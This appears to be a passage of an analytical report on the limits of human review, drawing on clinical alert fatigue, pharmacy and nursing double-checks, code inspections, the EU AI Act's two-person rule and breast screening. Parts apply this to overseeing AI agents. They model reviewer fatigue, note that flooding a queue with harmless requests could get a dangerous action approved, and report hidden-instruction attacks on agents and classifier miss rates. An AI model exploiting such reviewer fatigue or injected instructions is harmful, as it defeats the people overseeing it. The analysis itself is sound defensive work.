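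The share of alerts that clinicians accepted did not detectably differ with the number of patients they saw or visits they handled in a year. There was also little sign that clinicians got used to an alert over time. Of six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues followed from their introduction, only one showed an early peak and then a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. Alerts per visit and repetition therefore seem to matter more than overall workload, although yearly totals can't show whether someone tires during a day.

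These are comparisons between clinicians, not an experiment, and the 30% may have little to do with attention. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians have time to act on only a fixed number per visit, going from 3.2 reminders to 4.2 would lower the accepted share by 24% even if they read every one. The link with repeats could run the other way, since an ignored reminder may come back at the next visit. Unmeasured differences between patients can also distort such comparisons. Ancker and colleagues suspect that such a difference explains why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders.

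### Accepting an alert and making the right decision

Doctors often have good reason to override an alert. They may know the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or may already have ordered blood tests to watch for trouble. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in 11 called for further action before the patient's next regular visit.

*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review, reports that doctors in intensive care override about 90% of drug interaction alerts, and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, doctors therefore override about 76 rightly and 14 wrongly, and accept ten. If they were right to accept all ten, they should have accepted 24 and missed 14 of them, a miss rate of about 59% before rounding. If they were wrong to accept some of the ten, the miss rate is higher. This estimate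 is rough, but it shows that a 90% override rate can exaggerate how often doctors are wrong to override and still hide a high miss rate.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a study that found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

Accepting an alert also doesn't always change what a doctor prescribes. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many doctors who accepted an alert later prescribed the same thing again. The researchers counted an acceptance as an override if the patient got an identical prescription within 48 hours.

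### Alerts in tiers

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals over a year from February 2004. Both used the same service to detect drug interactions, but only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors accepted 29% at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

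The 100% figure reflects a software restriction rather than anyone's judgment, because the hospital with tiers used hard stops that blocked orders for both drugs when the interaction was in the most severe tier. The result for moderately severe alerts, 29% compared with 10%, is more informative. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide about the same data, suggests that doctors at the hospital with tiers responded more often because they faced fewer interruptions. That is plausible, but the two hospitals may also have differed in their patients, staff and habits.

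Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied a hospital that made the opposite change. In May 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own prescribing software with a commercial product. The old software blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, interrupted doctors about moderate ones, and showed the mildest in a line of text that needed no response. The new software interrupted doctors about all three levels and let them override any alert. The alerts for each level differed only in colour, icon and label.

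Interruptions rose from about two to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe alerts, again because the hard stops were gone, and from 29.3% to 7.5% for the middle tier. Some of the decline was harmless, because the new software warned about many less important combinations. But acceptance also fell for drug pairs that both the old and new software flagged. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin, it dropped from 31.7% to 17.9%.

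Wright and colleagues think the loss of clear tiers was probably the main cause. They rely partly on a result from Paterno and colleagues, which Wright and colleagues describe as a change over time in one system, although the study compared two hospitals. Several other things also changed at Brigham. The old software showed an alert as soon as the doctor chose a drug, while the new software waited until the doctor was signing all the orders. The doctor could then override a whole batch of alerts with one click, without giving a reason.

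### Switching off the milder alerts

The Boston hospital later provided a more direct test of load. In March 2016, it hid the mildest tier of interaction alerts unless a doctor asked to see them, which halved the number of interaction alerts shown. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle tier. These gains are small compared with the earlier losses. However, the test was weaker than the halving suggests. Doctors also received alerts about allergies, doses and other matters, so the total fell by only a fifth, from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Doctors may also have stopped trusting the system by then.

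Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off its intermediate-severity drug interaction alerts in January 2014. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) covers orders that triggered only one alert. Doctors accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change (2.1%) and 175 of 4,461 afterwards (3.9%).

This increase may not reflect any change in doctors' behaviour. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would by itself raise the overall rate from 2.1% to 3.9%. Their acceptance of other alerts didn't rise. It stayed at 7.7% for warnings about duplicate drugs and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy warnings.

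A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units provides stronger evidence, because it randomised when each unit changed its alerts and counted the drugs that patients received. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists would decide which interactions mattered on a ward where staff already monitor patients continuously, and the software would stop warning about the rest. One unit would switch over each month, in random order.

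The trial included 9,887 patients. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that the change led staff to give 12% to 14% fewer high-risk combinations. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations they did give.

Some of the benefit may have come from other parts of the programme. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so the trial gave them alerts for the first time. All nine received training and reports on their own prescribing. The main outcome counted only combinations that the panel considered important, so it would not reveal any harm from switching off the other alerts. Even so, this is the best evidence here that showing doctors fewer, better-chosen alerts can change what happens to patients.

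### A reviewer who tires after 25 decisions

None of these studies measured how a doctor's judgment changes between the first alert of a day and the fiftieth. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumes an answer and works out what it would mean for people who approve AI agents' actions. In the model, a program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on load:

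*r*(*l*) = max(*r*<sub>min</sub>, 1 − *s* × max(0, *l* − *C*)).

Here *l* is the number of actions the reviewer has judged, including the present one. *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of actions they can judge before they start to tire. *s* is the reliability they lose with each action after that, and *r*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest level they can reach. With *C* = 25, *s* = 0.02 and *r*<sub>min</sub> = 0.2, reliability is:

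- 1 − 0.02 × 0 = 1 at the 25th review;
- 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 at the 50th;
- 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2 at the 65th.

From then on, the reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which counted as dangerous. The best threshold sent 80 of the actions (64%) to the reviewer, and about 35 of the dangerous ones (42%) went ahead. When the reviewer had to judge all 125, about 47 of the dangerous ones (57%) went ahead.

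Under full escalation, all 47 went ahead because the tired reviewer missed them. At 64% escalation, some dangerous actions ran without review because their scores were too low, but the reviewer caught enough of the others that fewer went ahead overall. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 did best at 72% escalation, where 22% of dangerous actions went ahead, compared with 39% at full escalation.

If reviewers never tired, escalating almost everything would be best under Turan's figures, because the risk scores poorly separated safe actions from dangerous ones and Turan set the penalty for letting a forbidden action run at 50 times the penalty for an unnecessary review.

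### When one more escalation does harm

The same reasoning gives a general condition that doesn't depend on Turan's curve. Suppose a reviewer is going to judge *n* actions and the program adds one more, in position *k*. Let *q* be the expected harm if the new action runs without review, which is the chance that it is dangerous times the damage it would do. Reviewing it prevents *q* × *r*(*k*) of that harm on average.

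But every action from position *k* onwards now comes one place later, when the reviewer is slightly more tired. The chance of catching the action that was in position *j* falls from *r*(*j*) to *r*(*j* + 1). The extra escalation therefore does more harm than good if

*q* *r*(*k*) < Σ<sub>j</sub> *q*<sub>j</sub> [*r*(*j*) − *r*(*j* + 1)],

where the sum runs from *j* = *k* to *n* and *q*<sub>j</sub> is the expected harm from the action in position *j*. If the later actions all have the same expected harm, *Q*, the small losses add up to the whole decline between position *k* and the end of the queue. The condition then becomes

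*q*/*Q* < 1 − *r*(*n* + 1)/*r*(*k*).

So an extra escalation does harm overall if the ratio of the new action's risk to the later actions' risk is smaller than the proportion of reliability the reviewer loses by the end of the queue. Suppose the new action comes 25th in a queue that ends with the 50th. Reliability falls from 1 to 0.5, so adding the action does harm if it is less than half as risky as those behind it. If the queue ends with the 65th, the threshold rises to 80%. Counting the reviewer's time would slightly weaken the case for escalation. Anyone who can add harmless requests to the queue could also use this effect to get a dangerous one approved.

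An extra review helps when the condition fails, which is often. If the whole queue is within the reviewer's capacity, reliability doesn't fall and the right-hand side is zero. It is also zero if the reviewer is already at the lowest level, where one more review still has a 20% chance of catching something. Reviewing an action at the end of the queue delays no other reviews. A reviewer with a batch of actions could therefore start with the riskiest and work down, although this isn't possible when an agent has to wait for each answer before continuing.

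The condition also fails when the new action is as risky as the later ones, because *q*/*Q* is then 1 and the right-hand side is always less than 1. Fatigue is therefore a reason to escalate less only if the program can tell which actions are less risky.

### How much the model can establish

Turan states that the advantage of partial escalation follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which was not fitted to real reviewers. The curve starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Starting lower would let more danger through at every level of escalation, but it wouldn't remove the effect, because the condition depends on the proportional decline. A fall from 17% to 5%, if it was all due to fatigue, would be a proportional decline of 71%.

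The hospital evidence gives less support for such a steep curve. Ancker and colleagues found no link between acceptance and total work, and hiding half of the interaction alerts in Boston led to only a modest recovery. In the model, the reviewer judges all 125 actions without recovering at any point, but a half-hour break restored performance in Mackworth's experiments. If a break fully restored Turan's reviewer, they would catch every dangerous action in five sessions of 25 actions, with no need to escalate fewer actions.

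The label "dangerous" is also broad. Turan alone labelled the actions, and of the 83 labelled dangerous, 52 merely needed approval and only 31 were ones the agent should never take. The 42% is therefore not the share of disasters that would get through. Turan also deliberately chose many ambiguous or disguised actions. In ordinary work, a much larger share would be routine and far less risky than the rest, which would strengthen the case against escalating routine actions.

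To see how far people might disagree, Turan then had a language model label the same actions as three simulated raters, one instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic rater called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers might agree more or less than this, but they would probably also disagree about which actions deserve a person's time.

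### Dangerous actions with low scores

Under graded escalation, a dangerous action gets no human review if its score is too low. The table shows how much this matters in Turan's model, assuming the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Caught | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 125 | 83 | 40 | 43 (52%) |
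| 80, chosen by perfect scores | 80 | 52 | 31 (38%) |
| 80, chosen at random | 53 | 34 | 49 (59%) |
| 80, with every safe action scored above every dangerous one | 38 | 25 | 58 (70%) |

The 52% for full escalation is below Turan's 57%, probably because the dangerous actions in Turan's list tended to come late. Sending 80 actions is better than sending all 125 only if the 80 include at least 63 of the 83 dangerous ones. With random scores, the reviewer is less tired but sees too few of the dangerous actions for that to help.

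Wrong scores are a practical problem in hospitals. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared databases that hospitals can use to rate interactions. For the same 130 prescriptions, one database found 766 interactions and rated 343 of them "major". Another found 1,172 and rated 64 "major". A hospital that interrupted doctors only for major interactions would show them more than five times as many alerts with the first database as with the second.

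A high severity rating can also be wrong. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital, where doctors overrode 88.2%. Pharmacists checked some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2%. One combination of blood thinners caused about half of the alerts. Many of the "very severe" alerts were false alarms because the software flagged drugs prescribed too far apart in time and ignored relevant test results.

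The hospital could discover these false alarms because people had looked at the alerts. Missed problems are harder to notice because nobody reviews items with low scores. Claude Code's auto mode has the same weakness, since it returns to the user only after its classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent. The Baltimore hospital's researchers acknowledge that they may have switched off some clinically important alerts, which they could not have learned from their acceptance rates.

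An organisation can look for such errors by having someone carefully check a random sample of the items that nobody would normally see. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week. The program sends 500 to a person, who finds 40 dangerous ones. Someone else checks 300 of the other 9,500 and finds three. If that rate holds for all 9,500, the program let about 95 dangerous actions go ahead without review, which is about 70% of all the dangerous ones. With only three found, the true number could easily be anywhere from 20 to 275. But even if it were 20, a third of the dangerous actions would never have reached a person.

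The chance of finding at least one dangerous action in a sample of *n* is

1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *M*)]<sup>n</sup>,

where *p* is the share of unreviewed actions that are dangerous and *M* is the miss rate of the person checking the sample. If 1% are dangerous, a sample of 300 will reveal at least one 95% of the time with a perfect checker, and 78% of the time with one who misses half. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, even a perfect checker will find one just 3% of the time. For dangers that rare, an organisation would have to sample more heavily where a mistake would do the most damage, or plant known errors that look routine.

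These samples are meant to measure how well the scores work, so someone with time to spare can check them after the actions have run. Adding them to a busy reviewer's queue would be a mistake, because extra low-risk items are the ones most likely to do harm there.

Organisations should also repeat the check when they change the agent. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a method that chooses the cheapest escalation rule to meet a reliability target, then tests it on cases not used to choose it. Wang and colleagues cite its results for two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second system's errors were easier to identify in advance. A rule that works for one agent may therefore send people the wrong cases from another, even if both make about the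 same number of mistakes.

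## Adding more reviewers: code inspections and second checks of drug doses

Choosing better cases to send to reviewers doesn't help when they look at a dangerous one and approve it. The usual remedy is to have someone else check it too. David U's *Double-Checking* (2003), a column for hospital pharmacists, illustrates the benefit with arithmetic. If a pharmacy makes mistakes in 5% of prescriptions, and a colleague who checks them overlooks 5% of the mistakes, only 0.25% of prescriptions, or one in 400, go out wrong. Another checker with the same miss rate would reduce that to about one in 8,000.

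The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, meaning that one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about whether the next will miss the same error. The combined miss rate of *n* reviewers is then the product of their separate miss rates:

*M* = *M*<sub>1</sub> × *M*<sub>2</sub> × … × *M*<sub>n</sub>.

If either of two reviewers can stop an item, adding the second reduces missed errors but increases false alarms, because an acceptable item goes ahead only when both accept it. Two independent reviewers who each reject 5% of acceptable items will together reject nearly 10%. They also take about twice as much time as one.

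### Errors that both reviewers miss

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same things, because some errors are hard for everyone. For two reviewers, the exact formula is

*M* = *M*<sub>1</sub> × *M*<sub>2|1</sub> = *M*<sub>1</sub>*M*<sub>2</sub> + *C*,

where *M*<sub>2|1</sub> is the second reviewer's miss rate on errors that the first has missed, and *C* is the covariance between their misses. The covariance is zero if the misses are independent, and positive if errors that are hard for one reviewer also tend to be hard for the other.

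Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of errors. Half of these misses happen because the screen leaves out the necessary evidence, so nobody could find those errors. The other half are lapses, in which the reviewer overlooks one in nine of the visible errors. The table shows what a second, equally good reviewer adds.

| | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% |
| Two reviewers, if all misses were independent | 4% |
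| Two reviewers with the same evidence missing | 11% |
| The same two, each overlooking one in three visible errors | 20% |

If all the reviewers lack the same evidence, even a hundred of them would miss 10% of the errors. In the last row, each reviewer is less careful because someone else is also checking, so the two together do no better than one careful person.

David U makes a similar distinction between errors that arise in one person's mind, such as a slip in arithmetic, and errors that the task or display causes, such as misreading an inconspicuous decimal point. A colleague is unlikely to repeat a random slip but may well misread the same display. In one case, a pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's drug dose as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 mL. Another pharmacist independently recalculated the dose and also got 0.068 mL, but he missed the typing error because he read the 0.68 on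 the screen as the number he expected.

*Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, lists several reasons why staff put less effort into checks. They check from habit, trust the colleague whose work they are checking, or assume that someone else will catch any mistake. These explanations come from interviews and analyses of failed checks, which don't measure how much more often people miss errors. An organisation may also respond to a new layer of review by dropping an old one, as the company that doubled its output partly did when it introduced AI review.

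### Combining the classifier with a tester

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, six more than the classifier alone. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would have been

1,053 × (1 − 0.864 × 0.110) ≈ 953.

The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. If all 1,053 commands were different, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But if the study reused a few commands, one or two that were hard for both the testers and the classifier could explain the gap.

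The overlap reduced the number of commands caught by only about ten, though, because the testers missed most commands of every kind. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people as inattentive as these testers would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the classifier had allowed. At five seconds each, that would take about 244 hours.

The figure of 943 also assumes that people would review commands the same way after the classifier had filtered them. If they still saw every command it allowed, only about a ninth as many dangerous ones would reach them, and the baggage searches suggest they would catch a smaller share of them. They might also read less carefully if they knew a machine had already checked. But they might pay more attention if they saw only the few commands the classifier was unsure about.

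The extra reviewer can also be a machine. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when the agent had full access, and 5.83% of the time in a mode with automated review, or about 31% as often.

None of the attacks worked against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. However, fewer than one in 1,000 had worked against its latest models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the extra layer to prevent. It takes more cases to show that another check helps when the existing checks are better.

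### Eighty-eight inspections at Lucent

A much earlier experiment varied the number of reviewers during real software development. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied a team at the telecommunications company Lucent. From June 1994 to December 1995, the team wrote more than 55,000 lines of code for a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a machine can run. The compiler was part of the software for a telephone switching system.

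Each time a piece of code was ready, the researchers randomly chose how many people would inspect it and drew the reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers. The reviewers read the code separately, then met to go through it with its author. Some pieces went through two sessions with different reviewers. For some of these, the author had to repair the defects found in the first session before the second began. The table gives the number of inspections of each kind.

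| | One reviewer per session | Two per session | Four per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 7 | 26 | 13 |
| Two sessions, no repair between them | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Two sessions, with repair between them | 5 | 4 | 0 |

In code inspections at Lucent, a single reviewer found fewer defects per thousand lines than a team of two, but a team of four found no more than the team of two did. Splitting four people into two teams of two made no difference either. Porter and colleagues concluded that Lucent could halve its usual team of four without finding fewer defects.

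Larger teams used more working hours but didn't take longer to finish an inspection. The median wait from the request to the meeting was about ten working days for most arrangements, but 20 days when two teams of two inspected the code one after the other, with repairs in between. Only four inspections used that arrangement, because the team dropped it as too slow. The code's authors complained that it disrupted their schedules, since they normally saved repairs for quiet periods. Adding reviewers who work in parallel therefore mainly uses more labour, while adding successive layers can also cause delay.

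### Could the experiment have detected a benefit?

Porter and colleagues simulated the experiment in advance and reported that it could "reliably detect" a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the share of defects found, with as few as five inspections of each kind. But by their definition, "reliably" meant that a little over half of the simulated experiments gave a significant result, at a 90% confidence level rather than the more usual 95%. The experiment would therefore miss a real difference of this size almost half the time.

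The simulation also assumed an average of 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines, but the inspections found a median of 12. Either the code had far fewer defects than the simulation assumed, or the reviewers missed most of them. A typical piece of code had about 300 lines, so an inspection would find three or four defects. At that rate, the 26 single-session inspections by pairs would find about 94 defects and the 13 by teams of four about 47. With such small numbers, teams of four could find 30% more defects per inspection without the experiment detecting it.

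The formula for independent reviewers predicts roughly that benefit if each person misses half the defects. Two people would then find 75% and four would find 94%, which is 25% more. The Lucent result is therefore compatible with a worthwhile benefit from the extra reviewers. It is weaker evidence for a benefit as large as 64%, which the formula predicts if each person misses 80% of the defects.

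Another finding makes the result hard to interpret. Before the meeting, reviewers in teams of four each found about as many defects as those in pairs, and teammates rarely found the same ones, so four people should have found about twice as many in total. Porter and colleagues suggest that teams of four may have dismissed some real defects in their meetings, since they threw out a larger share of the issues that members raised. Alternatively, the separate comparisons may have been too imprecise to agree with each other.

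The evidence that two reviewers are better than one is also weak. It rests partly on seven single-reviewer inspections, which the team stopped doing because they seemed to find so little. Stopping after poor results tends to exaggerate a difference.

### What explained the differences between inspections

The number of defects varied widely between inspections that used the same arrangement. A follow-up analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), found that about half of the variation was related to the size of the code, what the code did, and whether either of two particular reviewers took part. It attributed only about 2% to team size, number of sessions and repairs. After adjustment for the other factors, neither team size (*p* = 0.6) nor the number of sessions (*p* = 0.5) had a significant effect.

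This analysis included the single-reviewer inspections, so even their apparent disadvantage may have had a cause other than the number of reviewers. One of the two influential reviewers happened never to inspect code alone.

The study measured the number of defects found, not the share, which is the same problem as in the Cisco study. The influence of the two reviewers is more informative because the researchers assigned people at random. It suggests that choosing the right reviewer may help more than adding another. But Porter and colleagues picked these two from 11 candidates using the same data, which probably exaggerates their influence. All the results also come from one project.

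Delay was harder to explain, with the model accounting for only about a quarter of its variation. Most of that quarter came from differences between code authors, who had to arrange the meetings. Porter and colleagues suspect that workloads, deadlines and competing priorities explain much of the rest.

### Independent and primed checks of medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original order without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the first nurse gives information that can influence the second. ISMP's example is a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"

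In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. To identify errors, a reviewer compared the observers' notes with the patients' records without knowing how the nurses had checked each dose.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent one for only 1.0%, or 36 doses. The other 6.5% had an incomplete double-check or none. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. Checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

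The interval is wide partly because only 231 doses lacked a full double-check, leaving few for comparison. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit from primed checks, and only 36 doses were checked independently, too few to test whether independent checks help. The study shows that a hospital can have very high compliance with a double-checking policy and almost no independent checking.

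Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy left the choice to them. These had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, according to PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary from the health research partnership behind the study. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 29% lower (95% interval 5% to 46%). Independent checking probably doesn't explain the difference, since only 1.7% of these checks were independent, according to Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter on medical safety. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make, but those who asked for one may also have already been more careful or less busy.

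*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, concludes that there is too little evidence to say that two checks are better than one. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent from primed checks, and none measured changes in harm to patients.

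### How much a second nurse catches

Simulations with planted errors measure miss rates more directly. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), nurses treated a simulated patient either alone or with a second nurse checking. According to ISMP's summary, nurses working alone caught 9% of dosing errors, and pairs caught 33%. For a wrong vial, the rates were 54% and 100%.

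Both results are better than the formula for independent reviewers predicts (17% for dosing errors and 79% for the vial). Talking to a colleague may have led nurses to rethink something they would otherwise have accepted. The difference could also be chance, since the trial had only 43 pairs of nurses. Even so, the pairs missed two thirds of the dosing errors.

In another study, *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors that a double-check could have caught before the child received the drug, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't recognise the mistake. The count may leave out errors that nurses caught and corrected, so it doesn't give a miss rate, but it shows that checking the right step is not always enough to catch an error.

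Changing the instructions can help more than adding people. ISMP describes a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for drugs intended for a different patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identity. If nurses using the ordinary checklist each caught 15% of the errors independently, it would take about ten of them to catch 80%.

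### When the signature becomes the goal

Rules about second checks are easiest to enforce by counting signatures. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that primed checks had developed to satisfy a requirement that two nurses sign. The researchers call the process "performative at best". Some nurses thought independent checks were pointless for familiar drugs, and one said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Nurses also lacked the time and staff for independent checks.

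*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip double-checks and how hospitals have tried to prevent it. On two American wards, training, posters and stickers for a second signature raised the share of insulin doses with a documented double-check from 35% to 72%, but nobody measured whether nurses caught more errors.

In a neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia, by contrast, the share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation fell from 79.3% to 4.7% after the unit retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure. The researchers blamed a shortage of available nurses and a reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues.

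The review also describes a more successful case, in which an American children's hospital built a two-person check of infusion pumps into the pause that staff already took before a procedure. Compliance rose from zero to 90%, and the checks caught four programming errors before they reached a patient. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these errors one careful person would have caught.

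### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a similar requirement for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. An organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

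The rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the settings where a wrong identification can do the most harm. According to the Act's explanatory text, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of the separate verifications could be enough as a record.

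The rule was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. The obligations for this category of high-risk system now start on 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

Having a second person check each match separately should help with individual lapses, but both people may make the same mistakes if they compare the same two photographs. Suppose a system proposes 100 wrong matches and each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20 of them. If their mistakes were independent, about four wrong matches would pass both checks. If ten of the 100 looked so alike that anyone would confirm them, about 11 would pass, as in the earlier example. A second reviewer who also knew where the identified person had been at the time could reject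 some of those ten.

The article also doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer. An organisation could have both people record their decisions before either sees the other's. That would fit the word "separately" better than asking the second person to confirm a match the first has already accepted.

### When another layer is worth adding

An extra check is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

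*e* × *M*<sub>1</sub> × (1 − *M*<sub>2|1</sub>) × *H* > *c*,

where *e* is the chance that an item is wrong, *H* is the harm if it goes ahead and *c* is the cost of the extra check, including any additional false alarms. The second reviewer matters only for errors that the first one misses. A person who catches 80% of errors overall may therefore add very little if the other 20% are the same ones that the first reviewer misses.

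Another layer of review is most likely to help when it brings different information. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison between two sources, such as a prescription and a label, and a double-check as the same comparison done twice. By this definition, two engineers who read the same code without seeing the original request are repeating one comparison and never comparing the code with the request. With a coding agent, users know what they meant, while the classifier can only infer it. In Anthropic's branch-deletion incident, asking the user "Did you mean the shared copies too?" would have used that knowledge, whereas a second machine check of the command's wording would not have.

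The second reviewer also needs to form a separate judgment, ideally before seeing anyone else's, and needs enough time to do so. If that time comes from people who are already reviewing, each added check increases their load and may cause them to miss more errors elsewhere. ISMP therefore recommends a few well-placed double-checks, and prefers barcode scanning for confirming the drug, dose and patient.

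Finally, the reviewer must be able to stop the action. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which junior nurses hesitated to ask senior nurses for a check for fear of annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. A formal right to object helps little if the reviewer doesn't feel able to use it, or sees the work only after the drug has been given or the command has run.

Moving an existing check may be better than adding one. ISMP gives the example of chemotherapy doses based on the patient's body surface area. The prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists may all calculate or confirm the body surface area, while nobody checks whether the drug is due on that day of the treatment plan.

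## Breast screening: one reader or two according to risk

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women have no cancer. American programmes normally use one reader, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. A radiologist who sees something suspicious can recall the woman for further tests. If the two readers disagree, a third may decide, or two radiologists may discuss the case at a consensus meeting and settle it there. Some programmes recall every woman whom either reader flags.

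### What a second radiologist adds

One programme of that last kind is in the southern Netherlands. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 mammograms from it, each read by two radiologists who did not know each other's decision.

| | First reader | Added by second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
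| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |
| False alarms per cancer found | 3.8 | 6.5 |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%. At 50 mammograms an hour, the second readings would have taken about 2,000 hours, or 24 hours for each additional cancer.

The first readers missed 250 cancers, including those that came to light over the next two years. The second readers caught 82 of these (33%), compared with the 71% of all the cancers that the first readers had caught. The first and second readers therefore missed many of the same cancers, partly because some weren't yet visible.

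The benefit may be smaller than the figure of 82 cancers suggests. Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader found, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some low-grade cancers would never harm the woman, and finding them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to treatment she doesn't need. Coolen and colleagues also can't be sure that the first readers would have worked the same way without a second reader.

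In other programmes, the second reader can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggests that second readers then copy some of the first reader's recalls. This increases false alarms, because the two readers have no disagreement for a third person to settle.

### Planted cases instead of a second reader

If one person reads each mammogram, the time saved could be used for planted cases that counteract the effect of rarity. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this idea in two laboratory experiments, each with 34 young adults. Most were undergraduates, and none of the students had training in mammography.

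In each experiment, seven pairs of people searched images, 4% of which contained a target. Under double screening, both members of a pair searched every image, and a reviewer settled their disagreements. Under the alternative, one person searched each ordinary image, and the researchers added catch trials, planted images that always contain a target. These raised the share of images with targets to 44%. Participants knew about the catch trials and received feedback only on those. Reviewers then checked the ordinary images that participants had flagged.

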